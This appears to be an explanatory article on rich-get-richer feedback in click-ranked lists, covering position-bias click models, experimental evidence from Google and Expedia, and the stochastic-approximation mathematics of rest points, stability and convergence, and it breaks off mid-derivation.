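# Rich-get-richer feedback in click-driven rankings: mechanism and long-run analysis

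## How do clicks on top-ranked items raise them further?

A popularity ranking orders items by the clicks they have received so far. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019), a mathematical study of such rankings, gives three examples: Reddit used to sort comments by upvotes, Google Scholar used to sort articles by citations, and Amazon has let shoppers sort products by number of reviews. People click more on items near the top, and those clicks keep the items there, so a popularity ranking partly measures its own effect. Researchers call this pattern rich-get-richer dynamics, or sometimes the Matthew effect. They mostly want to know whether the order ever settles and, if it does, whether the items people like best come first.

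### One visitor at a time

Each visitor sees the items in their current order, and the order affects which one they click. The site adds the click to that item's count and sorts the list again, breaking ties at random, before the next visitor sees it. Visitors influence one another only through the order of the list, so the feedback works even if the site doesn't show click counts.

Suppose a ranking has two items, A and B, and every visitor clicks exactly one of them. An item's appeal u is its tendency to attract clicks, leaving aside the effect of position. A has appeal 0.6 and B has appeal 0.4. An item's weight equals its appeal, doubled if the item is on top, and clicks are split in proportion to weight. With A on top, the weights are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so A gets 3/4 of the clicks. With B on top, the weights are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so A gets only 3/7 of the clicks and B gets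 4/7.

When both counts start at zero, a coin toss decides which item the first visitor sees on top. B wins that first click with probability ½ × 4/7 + ½ × 1/4 = 23/56, or about 41%. This is close to B's appeal, so position has little effect on average for the first visitor. The first click then decides the order for the second visitor, whose chance of clicking B is 4/7 if B won that click and 1/4 if A did. If B won it, perhaps because the first visitor had unusual taste, B's chance of the next click is more than twice what it would be if A had won. After 700 visitors who all saw B on top, the expected tally is 400 to 300 in B's favor, and anyone reading the counts would take B for the better item.

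Position bias means that an item gets extra clicks because of its place in a list, whatever its content. The position-bias factor β is how many times likelier a click becomes when an item moves up one place, all else equal. In the example, β = 2. Strictly, β applies to an item's weight and so to its odds against a rival. When A moves up, its share of clicks rises by a factor of 1.75, from 3/7 to 3/4, because the two shares must add up to one.

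### Three models of a click

The example uses one rule for determining which item in a ranking a visitor clicks. Computer scientists have proposed several such rules, which differ in what a visitor can do.

The position-based model splits a click into two events. A visitor examines position k with probability e_k, which depends only on the position, and then clicks an examined item i if it proves attractive, which happens with probability u_i:

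P(click on item i at position k) = e_k × u_i

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) describes the position-based model as foundational and still in use because it is simple and effective. In this model, a visitor may click several items or none. Suppose visitors always examine the top place and examine the lower one half the time. With A on top, A draws 0.6 clicks per visitor and B draws 0.2. With B on top, B draws 0.4 and A draws 0.3. The top item's share of clicks is again 3/4 when A leads and 4/7 when B leads, so the worked example agrees with a position-based model in which e₁/e₂ = 2.

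The cascade model, which Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, credits to Craswell and colleagues (2008), has the visitor read from the top down, click the first attractive item and stop. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the appeals of the items in list order, then

P(click at position k) = u_k × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) … (1 − u_(k−1))

This formula has no position parameter. A lower-ranked item loses clicks only because some visitors have already found what they wanted, so the advantage of the top place depends on which item holds it. Being first multiplies an item's click odds relative to the item below it by 1/(1 − u), which is 2.5 for A and about 1.7 for B.

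The one-click model comes from Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*. Each visitor clicks exactly one of M items, and an item's weight grows by the factor β with every place it climbs. If r_i is the rank of item i, with 1 at the top, then

P(click on item i) = β^(M − r_i) u_i / Σ_j β^(M − r_j) u_j

where the sum runs over all M items. Only the ratios of the appeals matter here, so 0.6 and 0.4 give the same result as 6 and 4. With M = 2 and β = 2 this is exactly the worked example. (Germano and colleagues let appeal differ between groups of visitors, whereas here everyone shares the same tastes.) Small factors compound over a long list. In most of their simulations they use β = 1.1 with twenty items, and the top place then carries about six times the weight of the bottom one.

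For A and B the three models give similar shares:

| Model | A's share when on top | B's share when on top | Clicks per visitor (A on top, B on top) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based, e = 1 and ½ | 75% | 57% | 0.80, 0.70 |
| Cascade | 79% | 53% | 0.76, 0.76 |
| One-click, β = 2 | 75% | 57% | 1, 1 |

In all three, B on top outdraws A. Under the cascade model it does so narrowly, with 0.40 clicks per visitor against 0.36.

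None of the three models exactly describes how people read a list. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of students searching with Google. The students tended to read downwards, but before clicking the third result they had looked at the second only 82.6% of the time and at the first only 73.9%. About half the time, they had also looked at the result just below the one they clicked. The eye-tracker may have missed some glances, since it also missed a few looks at links that students went on to click. Even so, people read less strictly in order than the cascade model assumes. The one-click model describes reading even more crudely, but it is useful for studying the feedback loop because every visitor adds exactly one click, so the total number of clicks always equals the number of visitors and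 the shares are easy to follow.

### Why the click counts cannot separate appeal from position

Suppose an analyst has a long log from a period in which B stood on top, and B took 4/7 of the clicks. In the one-click model the odds of B against A are

4/3 = β × (u_B / u_A)

The log can determine only the product on the right. The true values, β = 2 with appeals 0.4 and 0.6, satisfy the equation, but so do no position bias (β = 1) with an appeal of 4/7 for B, β = 4/3 with equally appealing items, and β = 4 with A three times as appealing as B. Data from a million more visitors would make the estimate of 4/3 more precise, but the analyst would still have one equation with two unknowns. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis make the same point about the position-based model, where many combinations of examination and appeal can explain the same clicks equally well.

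Swapping the items solves the problem. With A on top, the odds of A against B are 3 = β × (u_A / u_B). Multiplying this by the first equation cancels the appeals and gives β² = 4, so β = 2. Dividing it by the first equation cancels β and gives (u_A / u_B)² = 9/4, so A is one and a half times as appealing as B. The analyst therefore needs to observe the same items in different positions, for reasons unrelated to their appeal.

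A popularity ranking provides few such swaps. Once B has a comfortable lead, visitors keep seeing it on top, so the log mostly records one order. Ordinary search logs have a related problem, because the engine puts the results it estimates to be best first. Higher positions therefore tend to hold more relevant results, and a naive analysis attributes to position clicks that were due to relevance.

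### Evidence from reordered lists

Joachims and colleagues first had 34 students answer ten questions, starting from Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more, perhaps because Google had put the better result first. To test this, the researchers recruited 22 more students and split them into three groups. One saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page of results in reverse. A proxy server rewrote each page before it was displayed, and none of the students suspected a change. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their abstracts (title, snippet and address) looked.

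The most informative cases are those in which a student clicked only one of the top two results. Under Google's order, when the judges also preferred the first result, students chose it 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the first 5 times out of 7. In the swapped group, when the judges preferred the second result, students chose the first 10 times out of 17. If only relevance affected clicks, students would choose the better result equally often in either position. The counts are too small to estimate β from, and the significance test treats each results page as an independent trial although each student contributed several. Still, it is hard to see how relevance alone could produce these counts.

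Students in the reversed group read further down instead of clicking blindly at the top, and the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often (0.64 times per query against 0.80), and on results that the judges thought less relevant. Appeal and position both matter, and a bad order leaves visitors worse off even when they work to get around it.

A much larger test became possible when the travel site Expedia released data from its own experiment. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, a dissertation later published as a journal article, analysed 166,036 hotel searches made between November 2012 and June 2013. In roughly a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order. This provides the swaps needed in the worked example, across thousands of hotels at once.

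Ursu compared click rates by position in the random lists, allowing for each hotel's price, stars, reviews and location. Hotels in the first five places were 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those in place 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10, 1.4 for places 11 to 15 and 0.8 for places 16 to 20. About 4% of all hotel displays in the data led to a click, so the advantage of the first five places is larger than the average click rate. The advantage shrinks fastest near the top, roughly as it would if it fell by a constant ratio with each place.

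When hotels were listed in random order, a hotel's position had no detectable effect on whether someone who clicked it went on to book. Under Expedia's own order, clicks on hotels near the top were also more likely to lead to bookings, as one would expect if the site had put better matches there. Estimating position bias from that order alone would have overstated it.

Sites that rank by sales in the hope of a cleaner signal create the same feedback loop, with a delay. A sale requires a click, and clicks depend on position, so higher positions still produced more bookings overall.

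Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it oversampled those that ended in a booking. The data therefore omit people who looked at a randomly ordered list and left without clicking, which makes the absolute click rates too high. Ursu argues that comparisons between positions are still valid despite this selection. That seems right for the broad pattern, though the visitors who left at once may well have been the least willing to scroll.

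### Attention, trust and visible counts

Position bias in clicks can have more than one cause. One is attention, since reading further down takes effort and many people never see the lower items. Another is trust. A visitor may look at both of the top two results and still click the first, assuming the site had a reason for putting it there. Joachims and colleagues favour trust as the explanation for the top of the Google page, because the students they studied viewed the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more.

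Ma goes further and treats the reliance on rank as sensible behaviour. In his model, a user knows that the list follows an informative but noisy score, spends a little effort inspecting each item, and stops when the best item found so far stands out enough. Such a user concentrates on the top of the list without being biased in the ordinary sense. In a click-driven list, this means that a better ranking leads fewer people to look past the first item, so the site gets less evidence about whether something lower down deserved promotion.

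Ursu used Expedia's "opaque offers", advertisements for an unnamed hotel at a discount, to test whether position affects clicks through visitors' expectations or through the effort of searching. Expedia often reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for these offers. An offer pushes the hotels below it down by one place without changing their order. If visitors judge a hotel by how many hotels the site ranked above it, the offer should increase the effort of reaching the hotel but leave their expectations unchanged. Visitors clicked the displaced hotels less, so Ursu concludes that position affects clicks through search cost. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates the average effect of a position at $1.92, below earlier estimates that lacked experimental variation. The conclusion depends on visitors counting hotels and ignoring height on the page, and the advertisement itself may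 have drawn some attention away from the hotels.

The hotel result and the Google result can both be true. People searching Google in 2005 had long found its first result to be good. Expedia's random lists gave visitors no such experience, and each entry showed its price and star rating. Whether the cause is trust in the ranking or the effort of scrolling makes little difference to the loop, because either one puts β above 1. The cause would matter to a site that wanted to weaken the effect, because telling visitors that an order is arbitrary might reduce trust but would not make scrolling easier.

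A visible popularity count, such as "12,000 downloads", can also attract clicks whatever the item's position, because people take other people's choices as a sign of quality. On a site that sorts by downloads and shows the counts, the top item always has the highest count, so an experiment has to hide the counts, or shuffle the order while showing them, to separate the effect of the counts from the effect of position. Visitors in the worked example see no counts, so all of B's extra clicks there come from position. Analytis and colleagues warn that correcting only for attention leaves some of the leader's advantage in place if an item's popularity changes how useful it seems to people.

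### How large the effect is

Randomising a live site costs money and goodwill, which has led some companies to look for substitutes. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, took 8,439 searches from the travel-activities site Viator, made between March and May 2025, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini score each result's relevance from 0 to 100. They then compared results with equal scores in different places. If s is the score and p the place, their estimate of the chance that a visitor examines place p is the average, over all scores, of

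P(click | s, p) / P(click | s, place 1)

The division cancels appeal, much as the swap does for A and B, provided that items with equal scores are equally appealing. If Viator's ranking used information the language model lacked, the better items within each score group would tend to sit higher, and the estimate of position bias would include their extra appeal. Petrov and colleagues checked by repeating the estimate separately for excellent, good and fair items, and the three curves almost coincided. This is reassuring, although all three could contain the same error.

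A constant factor β per position describes a plain vertical list fairly well but other layouts only roughly. In Viator's results grid, the chance that a user examines an item dropped much more steeply from the first column to the second than from the third to the fourth. In the second row, it rose by about 10% from the third cell to the fourth, at the screen's edge. In the third row, which most people reach only by scrolling, the difference between left and right nearly vanished.

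Software agents that shop for people are sensitive to position too. In randomised trials, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that placement alone shifted their choices, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top after one update. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where agents chose among three identical businesses, position effects were modest overall, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed contractor 66.7% of the time.

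In the worked example, the size of β decides whether the loop can keep the wrong item on top. B draws more clicks than A from the top place only if β × 0.4 exceeds 0.6, which means β above 1.5. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) estimates β at 1.09 from randomly ordered lists of ten news items. At that value, B on top would get about 42% of the clicks, and A would eventually overtake it. A one-place advantage therefore can't keep B ahead when the appeals are 0.6 and 0.4. It can when they are 0.51 and 0.49, because B then needs only a β above 1.04 to hold a lead gained from a few early clicks.

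## How is the loop turned into a differential equation?

Whether B can hold an early lead depends on how the click shares move over thousands of visitors. Part of that movement is random, because no one can predict the next visitor's click. The rest is systematic, because the current shares affect the chance of each click. The usual method is to write the process as a recursion that separates the two parts, then study the systematic part alone as a differential equation.

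### From click counts to a recursion

Let c_A(n) be the number of clicks A has received when the list has had n clicks in all. A's click share is x_A(n) = c_A(n)/n. Let I be 1 if the next visitor clicks A and 0 if not. Then the new count is c_A(n) + I, the new total is n + 1, and the new share is

x_A(n+1) = (n x_A(n) + I) / (n + 1)

Since n x_A(n) equals (n + 1) x_A(n) − x_A(n), this is the same as

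x_A(n+1) = x_A(n) + (1/(n+1)) × [I − x_A(n)]

Each click moves the share a fraction 1/(n+1) of the way towards 1 if the click goes to A, or towards 0 if it goes to B. That fraction is the step size, the weight of a new click in the current score.

Now let p_A(x) be the chance that the next visitor clicks A when the shares are x. Split the outcome I into this chance and a remainder, I = p_A(x) + [I − p_A(x)], and call the remainder noise. Doing this for every item at once, with x as the list of all shares and p(x) as the list of all click chances, gives

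x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/(n+1)) × [p(x(n)) − x(n) + noise]

So far this is only algebra, and the recursion is exact. The noise for A equals 1 − p_A with probability p_A and −p_A with probability 1 − p_A, so its average is p_A(1 − p_A) − (1 − p_A)p_A = 0 whatever happened before. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, derive the same recursion for a broad family of processes in which each newcomer picks an option with a chance that depends on how many people picked it before. (The classical Pólya urn is the simplest member: draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, repeat.)

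At any single click, the random part of the change in A's share is much larger than the systematic part. Suppose A has 60 of the first 100 clicks and the next visitor clicks A with probability 0.65. A's share will rise by 0.0040 or fall by 0.0059, but the expected change is only 0.05/101, or about 0.0005. Over many clicks, the systematic changes add up while the random ones largely cancel. If the 0.05 gap between A's click probability and its share persisted while the total number of clicks doubled from 100 to 200, it would add about 0.035 to A's share, and the accumulated noise would typically be about as large. If the gap persisted while the total doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, it would again add about 0.035, but the noise would typically be only about 0.003.

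### Dropping the noise

Without the noise, each click changes the shares by (1/(n+1)) × [p(x) − x]. Treating 1/(n+1) as a short interval of time dt turns this into the mean dynamics:

dx/dt = p(x) − x

An item's share of past clicks rises when its chance of getting the next click exceeds that share, and falls when the chance is lower.

Germano and Sobbrio (2016), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, apply this method to a search engine that ranks websites by popularity. Their engine keeps a score for each site and moves it slightly towards the probability that the latest visitor clicks there. They shrink the latest visitor's weight in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of visitors so far, and replace that visitor's unknown tastes with the average over all visitors. The resulting differential equation has the same form, with each score's rate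 of change given by the click probability minus the current score.

The theory of random recursions with small steps is called stochastic approximation. Robbins and Monro founded it in 1951 with a method for finding the root of a function from noisy measurements. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) treats such recursions as dynamical systems. The convergence theorems give conditions on p and the step sizes under which the noise can be ignored. If a site always gives the newest click the same weight, for instance, the steps never shrink, so the noise never dies out.

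Some authors call the right-hand side of the equation, p(x) − x, the "mean field", because it averages over what the next visitor might do, given the current shares. Physicists use the same phrase for a different approximation, in which each member of a large population responds to the average state of all the others instead of to its particular neighbours. The approximation used here needs many clicks rather than a large population, and it works for a list with two items and one visitor at a time.

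### Time runs on the logarithm of clicks

Because a click advances the equation's clock by 1/(n+1), going from n clicks to m clicks takes

1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/m ≈ ln(m/n)

units of time. Going from 100 clicks to 1,000 takes 2.298 units by the exact sum, and ln 10 is 2.303. Going from 100,000 to a million also takes 2.3 units, although it requires 900,000 clicks instead of 900. A list with a steady 1,000 clicks a day gets through as much of this time between day 1 and day 10 as between day 100 and day 1,000.

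Gottfried and Grosskinsky state the same relation for a list that already has N clicks, where n more clicks correspond to a time of ln(1 + n/N) in the equation. If the equation needs a time t* to bring the shares close to their final values, the list needs about N(e^t* − 1) further clicks. This number is proportional to N, so undoing a lopsided start takes a hundred times as many clicks on a list that already has 10,000 as on one that has 100. The feedback is just as strong later on, but it takes longer to outweigh more old clicks.

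### A smooth model of the feedback

To use the equation, one needs a formula for p(x). A common choice is

p_i(x) = u_i x_i^α / Σ_j u_j x_j^α

where u_i is item i's appeal and α, the feedback exponent, is the power to which an item's click share is raised when it attracts the next click. With α = 0 past clicks have no influence, and A and B get 60% and 40% of the clicks for ever. If one item has four times as many clicks as another, its appeal counts double when α = 1/2, fourfold when α = 1 and sixteenfold when α = 2. Gottfried and Grosskinsky use the same formula, though they write β for the exponent, which is the position-bias factor here.

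The total number of clicks cancels from the fraction, so the formula gives the same result with shares or raw counts, and p depends on x alone. Under other rules, p also depends on the total. In one model of a music-download experiment, each song starts with a bonus proportional to its appeal, worth up to about 200 downloads, which matters a lot at first but very little later. In such cases, the mean dynamics use the limit of the click chances as the total grows.

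*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) adds position to the formula by multiplying each product's quality by the visibility of its place on the page. In its model, the display order stays fixed, and the feedback comes from customers seeing how popular each product is. In the worked example, a site that always kept B on top would in effect raise B's appeal from 0.4 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 for A, and the analysis below would apply with those numbers.

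### Finding the rest points

A rest point is a set of shares at which the mean dynamics stand still, so that p(x) = x. In the smooth model, shares of 100 and 0 always qualify, because an item without clicks has no chance of getting any. (For this reason the model has to start each item with at least one click.) To find a rest point at which both items keep some clicks, write x for A's share and set the odds of the next click equal to the odds of the clicks so far:

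(0.6/0.4) × (x/(1 − x))^α = x/(1 − x)

Solving for the odds gives

x/(1 − x) = 1.5^(1/(1 − α))

For α = 1/2 the odds are 1.5² = 2.25, and A's share is 2.25/3.25, about 69%. For α = 2 the odds are 1.5⁻¹ = 2/3, so A's share is 40%. For α = 1 the two sides always differ by a factor of 1.5, so there is no such rest point.

### Testing whether a rest point is stable

Under the mean dynamics, shares that start exactly at a rest point stay there, but individual clicks move real shares away from it, so the rest point is stable only if the dynamics push them back. With two items, one can plot A's click chance p(x) against A's share x and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve meets the diagonal at the rest points. Germano and Sobbrio test stability by how the curve crosses the diagonal. If it passes from above to below as x increases, A's share rises when it is slightly too low and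 falls when it is slightly too high, so the rest point is stable. If it passes from below to above, any small deviation grows.

The slope makes this precise. In the smooth model, the odds of a click on A are p/(1 − p) = 1.5 × (x/(1 − x))^α. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

p′(x) / [p(1 − p)] = α / [x(1 − x)]

At an interior rest point, p(x) = x, so the brackets cancel and p′(x) = α. The right-hand side of the mean dynamics, p(x) − x, therefore has slope α − 1 there, which is the eigenvalue. A small deviation from the rest point evolves like e^((α−1)t), so it dies out if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1. The eigenvalue does not depend on the appeals, so they affect where the interior rest point lies but not whether it is stable.

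In a longer list, the shares can deviate in several directions, so the test uses the matrix of all the slopes (the Jacobian). The rest point is stable if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts and unstable if any has a positive real part. In the smooth model, if the shares deviate from the interior rest point by small amounts v_i, which must add up to zero, the click chances deviate by αv_i, so every deviation has eigenvalue α − 1, whatever the number of items.

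The eigenvalue also determines how fast a small deviation shrinks. Since t is the logarithm of the number of clicks n, the deviation shrinks like n^(α−1). Halving it takes four times as many clicks when α = 1/2, and about a thousand times as many when α = 0.9. *Popularity Signals* found quick convergence in simulations with exponents below 1, but the formula implies that convergence is slow when the exponent is just below 1. Noise fades only like n^(−1/2), and the slower of the two effects determines the pace. Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite a proof that, for equally appealing items, the shares converge at the rate n^(α−1) when α is between 1/2 and 1, and at the rate n^(−1/2) when α is below 1/2.

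### What happens below, at and above α = 1

There is a simple way to solve the mean dynamics for the smooth model. Give each item its own growth equation on a shared artificial clock s:

dc_A/ds = 0.6 c_A^α and dc_B/ds = 0.4 c_B^α

At every moment the two counts grow in the ratio of the items' click chances, so they follow the same path as the mean dynamics. This has an exact counterpart for the random process. Gottfried and Grosskinsky let each item collect clicks independently of the others, after random waiting times whose rate equals the item's current weight. Rubin's theorem shows that the resulting order of clicks has the same probabilities as in the original process.

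Suppose that B had a lucky start and A has only 30 of the first 100 clicks. The equations then give the following shares for A:

| Clicks so far | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 53% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 73% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 86% | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 93% | 0.008% |

**When α = 1/2**, the square roots of the counts grow at steady rates, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The starting counts matter less and less, so the ratio of A's count to B's tends to (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25, the 69 to 31 split found above. A draws level with B when each has 200 clicks. This split is a stable rest point, while the rest points at 0% and 100% are unstable, so every start leads to the same split. A's share takes about 130,000 clicks to come within one percentage point of its limit, and would take about 13 million if the counts had started at 3,000 and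 7,000.

The feedback amplifies the difference in appeal from 60:40 to 69:31, and the effect grows with α. The split is 88:12 at α = 0.8 and 98:2 at α = 0.9.

When **α = 1**, both counts grow exponentially on the artificial clock, A's like e^(0.6s) and B's like e^(0.4s). B's count is therefore proportional to A's count raised to the power 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Since A ends up with nearly all the clicks, B's clicks grow like n^(2/3) and its share shrinks like n^(−1/3), so a thousandfold increase in traffic cuts that share only by a factor of about ten. B keeps collecting clicks without limit while its share tends to zero, which Gottfried and Grosskinsky call a weak monopoly. They prove that the most appealing item gets this monopoly with certainty, whatever the starting counts. The random early clicks affect only the constant in front of n^(2/3).

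The slope test gives the same result. When A's share is 1, the slope of p(x) is u_B/u_A = 2/3, so the eigenvalue is −1/3 and the rest point is stable. When A's share is 0, the slope is 3/2 and the eigenvalue is +1/2, so even a tiny share for A grows.

If the appeals are equal and α = 1, the process is the classical Pólya urn. Then p(x) = x for every x, so every split is an equilibrium of the differential equation. The actual shares still fluctuate at first, then settle on a random split. The differential equation cannot determine that split because only noise moves the shares.

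When α = 2, the reciprocal of each count falls at a steady rate on the artificial clock, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A count becomes infinite when its reciprocal reaches zero, and the item whose count does so first takes all later clicks. B starts with 70 clicks, and its count becomes infinite at s = (1/70)/0.4 = 1/28. A starts with 30, and its count would become infinite later, at s = (1/30)/0.6 = 1/18. At s = 1/28, A's count is 84, so A gains only 54 more clicks, however many visitors come.

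A wins if 0.6 times its count exceeds 0.4 times B's count, which happens when A's share is above 0.4. A share of 0.4 is the unstable rest point, with eigenvalue +1, and it separates the basins of the two attractors. An attractor is a stable rest point or set, and its basin is the set of starting shares from which the mean dynamics lead to it. A's basin is larger because A has greater appeal, but the mean dynamics still lead to B's attractor if A's share starts below 0.4.

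Gottfried and Grosskinsky call the outcome a strong monopoly because the losing items get only finitely many clicks. They show that it is certain when α is above 1, and that every item has some chance of winning. The boundary at 0.4 therefore predicts the winner reliably only when the starting counts are large, because luck can carry the shares across it when each item has only a handful of clicks. Under the mean dynamics, a list that starts exactly on the boundary stays there forever, but the real process eventually leaves, after a number of clicks that grows faster than the starting total.

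The theory predicts one long-run outcome below α = 1 and two above it, but a real list's behaviour would not change abruptly there. At α = 0.95, the stable split gives A 99.97% of the clicks. At α = 1.05, B can win only if A's share starts below about 0.03%. In both cases A slowly takes almost all the clicks from nearly any starting share, so data from a few million clicks could hardly distinguish the two. The starting share below which A can lose rises quickly with α, to 12% at α = 1.2 and 45% at α = 3.

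### What a smooth score assumes

In the smooth model, A draws more clicks with 90% of past clicks than with 51%. Under a strict rank order, the size of the lead has no effect. In the worked example with β = 2, A gets 3/4 of the clicks at any share above 50% and 3/7 at any share below it. As Analytis and colleagues point out, A's click probability is then constant on each side of one half, with a jump between the two values.

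A smooth p(x) therefore needs something that conveys the size of the lead to visitors. Visible counts could do that, as in *Popularity Signals*. So could a site that ordered items partly by lottery, with better odds for items with more clicks. Germano and Sobbrio treat the ranking itself as a numerical score to keep the mathematics tractable. They interpret this score as the probability that the engine directs a visitor to a given site if nothing else matters.

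The smooth model also exaggerates how far an item's share of new clicks can fall. In that model, an item whose share tends to zero gets almost no new clicks, while the lower item in the worked example's list always gets at least a quarter of them. No value of α reproduces this. A very large α makes the smooth curve as steep as the jump, but it also gives the leader nearly 100% of the clicks instead of 3/4 or 4/7.

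Differences in taste have a similar softening effect. Some visitors in Germano and Sobbrio's model want only sites that report one view, so no group of sites can lose its whole audience. Suppose, in the worked example with α = 2, that a tenth of visitors always click A, another tenth always click B, and the others follow the smooth formula. A's click chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 p(x), and the rest points move from 0%, 40% and 100% to about 12%, 36% and 89%. The outer two are still stable, so early clicks still decide which item leads, but the trailing item keeps about a tenth of the traffic.

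Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions are usually hypothetical and can barely be measured in real systems. The exponent is therefore better seen as a way to classify possible behaviours than as a known property of any website.

The calculations also assume that p is smooth. The slope test only works where p has a slope, and the standard guarantee that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point requires that p does not jump. Under a strict rank order, p jumps where A and B are tied, as they are when a new list starts with zero clicks each.

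## What do the convergence theorems establish, and what do they leave open?

The mean dynamics are a differential equation that leaves out the chance affecting every click on a real list. Convergence theorems give conditions under which the click shares of a real list can still end up only where that equation allows.

### The main theorem

Let F(x) = p(x) − x be the drift, the speed and direction in which the mean dynamics move the shares. The recursion from the last section is then

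x(n+1) = x(n) + γ(n) × [F(x(n)) + noise], with γ(n) = 1/(n+1)

where γ(n) is the step size. Early work on such recursions, including a 1978 book by Kushner and Clark, concentrated on equations with simple geometry, for instance those whose solutions all run downhill to a minimum. Benaïm and his collaborators extended the theory to equations with more complicated solutions. Pemantle, in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, sets out the resulting theorem, which has three conditions:

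- The drift has no jumps and no infinitely steep stretches (mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity), so the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the noise averages zero, and its variance stays below some fixed number.
- The steps add up to infinity but their squares do not: Σγ(n) = ∞ and Σγ(n)² < ∞.

A list that counts all clicks equally always meets the conditions on noise and steps. The noise averages zero by construction and never exceeds 1 in absolute value for any one item. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have an infinite sum, while their squares sum to π²/6, or about 1.64. The drift condition, however, excludes some lists, including those that sort strictly by clicks.

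If the steps had a finite sum, the shares could move only a limited distance and might stop far from any rest point. If the squares of the steps had an infinite sum, the noise might never die out. For example, a theorem in Pemantle's survey applies to two equally appealing items that attract clicks in proportion to their scores. If each new click adds 1% to the total score, however large the total already is, chance alone drives one item's share to 100%.

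The theorem still holds when the recursion has small errors, provided that the errors, multiplied by the step sizes, have a finite sum. This covers many rules under which the click chances depend on the total number of clicks. In the earlier music-download model, each song's starting bonus causes an error that shrinks like 1/n, and Σ 1/n² is finite. Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that the condition fails when an item's weight is the logarithm of its count. The click chances then approach their limits with an error that shrinks only like 1/ln n, and Σ 1/(n ln n) is infinite.

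The limit set of a run is the set of points that the shares keep returning arbitrarily close to, however long the run lasts. If the shares converge, the limit set is a single point. The theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the limit set is in one piece, solutions of the differential equation that start in it never leave it, and it contains no attractor smaller than itself.

In the smooth model with α = 2, A's share has stable rest points at 0% and 100% and an unstable one at 40%. Only these three points pass the test, so A's share must converge to one of them. It cannot keep moving between 40% and 100% forever, for example. That interval is in one piece, and solutions that start in it stay in it, but it fails the test because it contains the attractor at 100%. Any run that kept coming close to 100% would converge to it.

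### Why the noise averages out

Suppose a list already has n clicks. The noise in later clicks enters A's share with weights 1/(n+1), 1/(n+2) and so on. Each piece of noise has variance at most 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss, and the pieces are uncorrelated because each averages zero whatever came before. The variances therefore add, and their total is at most

1/4 × [1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …] < 1/(4n)

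After n clicks, the total noise from all future clicks has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 clicks and half a point after 10,000. By Doob's inequality, the chance that this accumulated noise ever exceeds δ is at most 1/(4nδ²). For a list with 10,000 clicks and a δ of two percentage points, this bound is about 6%.

The drift has no such limit. In the smooth model with α = 1/2, A's drift is at least 0.047 whenever its share lies between 40% and 60%. Because the steps add up to infinity, a drift of that size would eventually carry the share any distance, so the share must leave the interval at the top. Once the remaining noise is much smaller than the interval, the share cannot fall back through it.

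Pemantle applies this argument to every interval where the drift keeps one sign. These intervals cover everything except the rest points, so with two items the share must approach the set of rest points. The argument requires only that p be continuous. Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved the result in 1980, and Renlund (2011), in *Limit theorems for stochastic approximation algorithms*, adds that the share always converges to a single value.

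With three or more items, the shares can move around a rest point instead of towards it or away from it, so dividing a line into intervals no longer works. The proof instead solves the equation starting from the run's current shares and measures the greatest distance between the solution and the run over a window of fixed length T on the equation's clock. As the run goes on, this distance tends to zero for every T. A window of T = 2.3 covers the growth from n clicks to 10n clicks, so late in a run the equation accurately predicts the shares over the next tenfold growth in traffic. But no single solution has to stay close to the run forever, because near an unstable rest point a tiny deviation can move the run onto another solution with a quite different future.

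### A quantity that rises along every path

The theorem allows shares that never settle. Suppose that seeing A's popularity makes visitors want B, seeing B's makes them want C, and seeing C's makes them want A. If these effects are strong enough, the equation could have a solution that cycles forever, and Pemantle notes that random recursions can and do follow such cycles. On a click-driven list, each round would take more clicks than the last by a constant factor. If one round took 2.3 units of the equation's time, the list's total clicks would grow tenfold during each round.

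To rule out cycles, it is enough to find a quantity that rises along every solution, because a path that returned to its starting point would have to bring the quantity back down. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. (They usually take one that falls, which differs only in sign.) For the smooth model, one such quantity is

S(x) = Σ u_i x_i^α

which is also the denominator in the formula for p. Along a solution of the mean dynamics, each share changes at the rate p_i − x_i, so

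dS/dt = Σ α u_i x_i^(α−1) (p_i − x_i)

By the definition of p, u_i x_i^α equals S p_i. Substituting this gives

dS/dt = α S Σ (p_i/x_i) (p_i − x_i)

The differences p_i − x_i add up to zero, so subtracting 1 from each factor p_i/x_i leaves the sum unchanged, and

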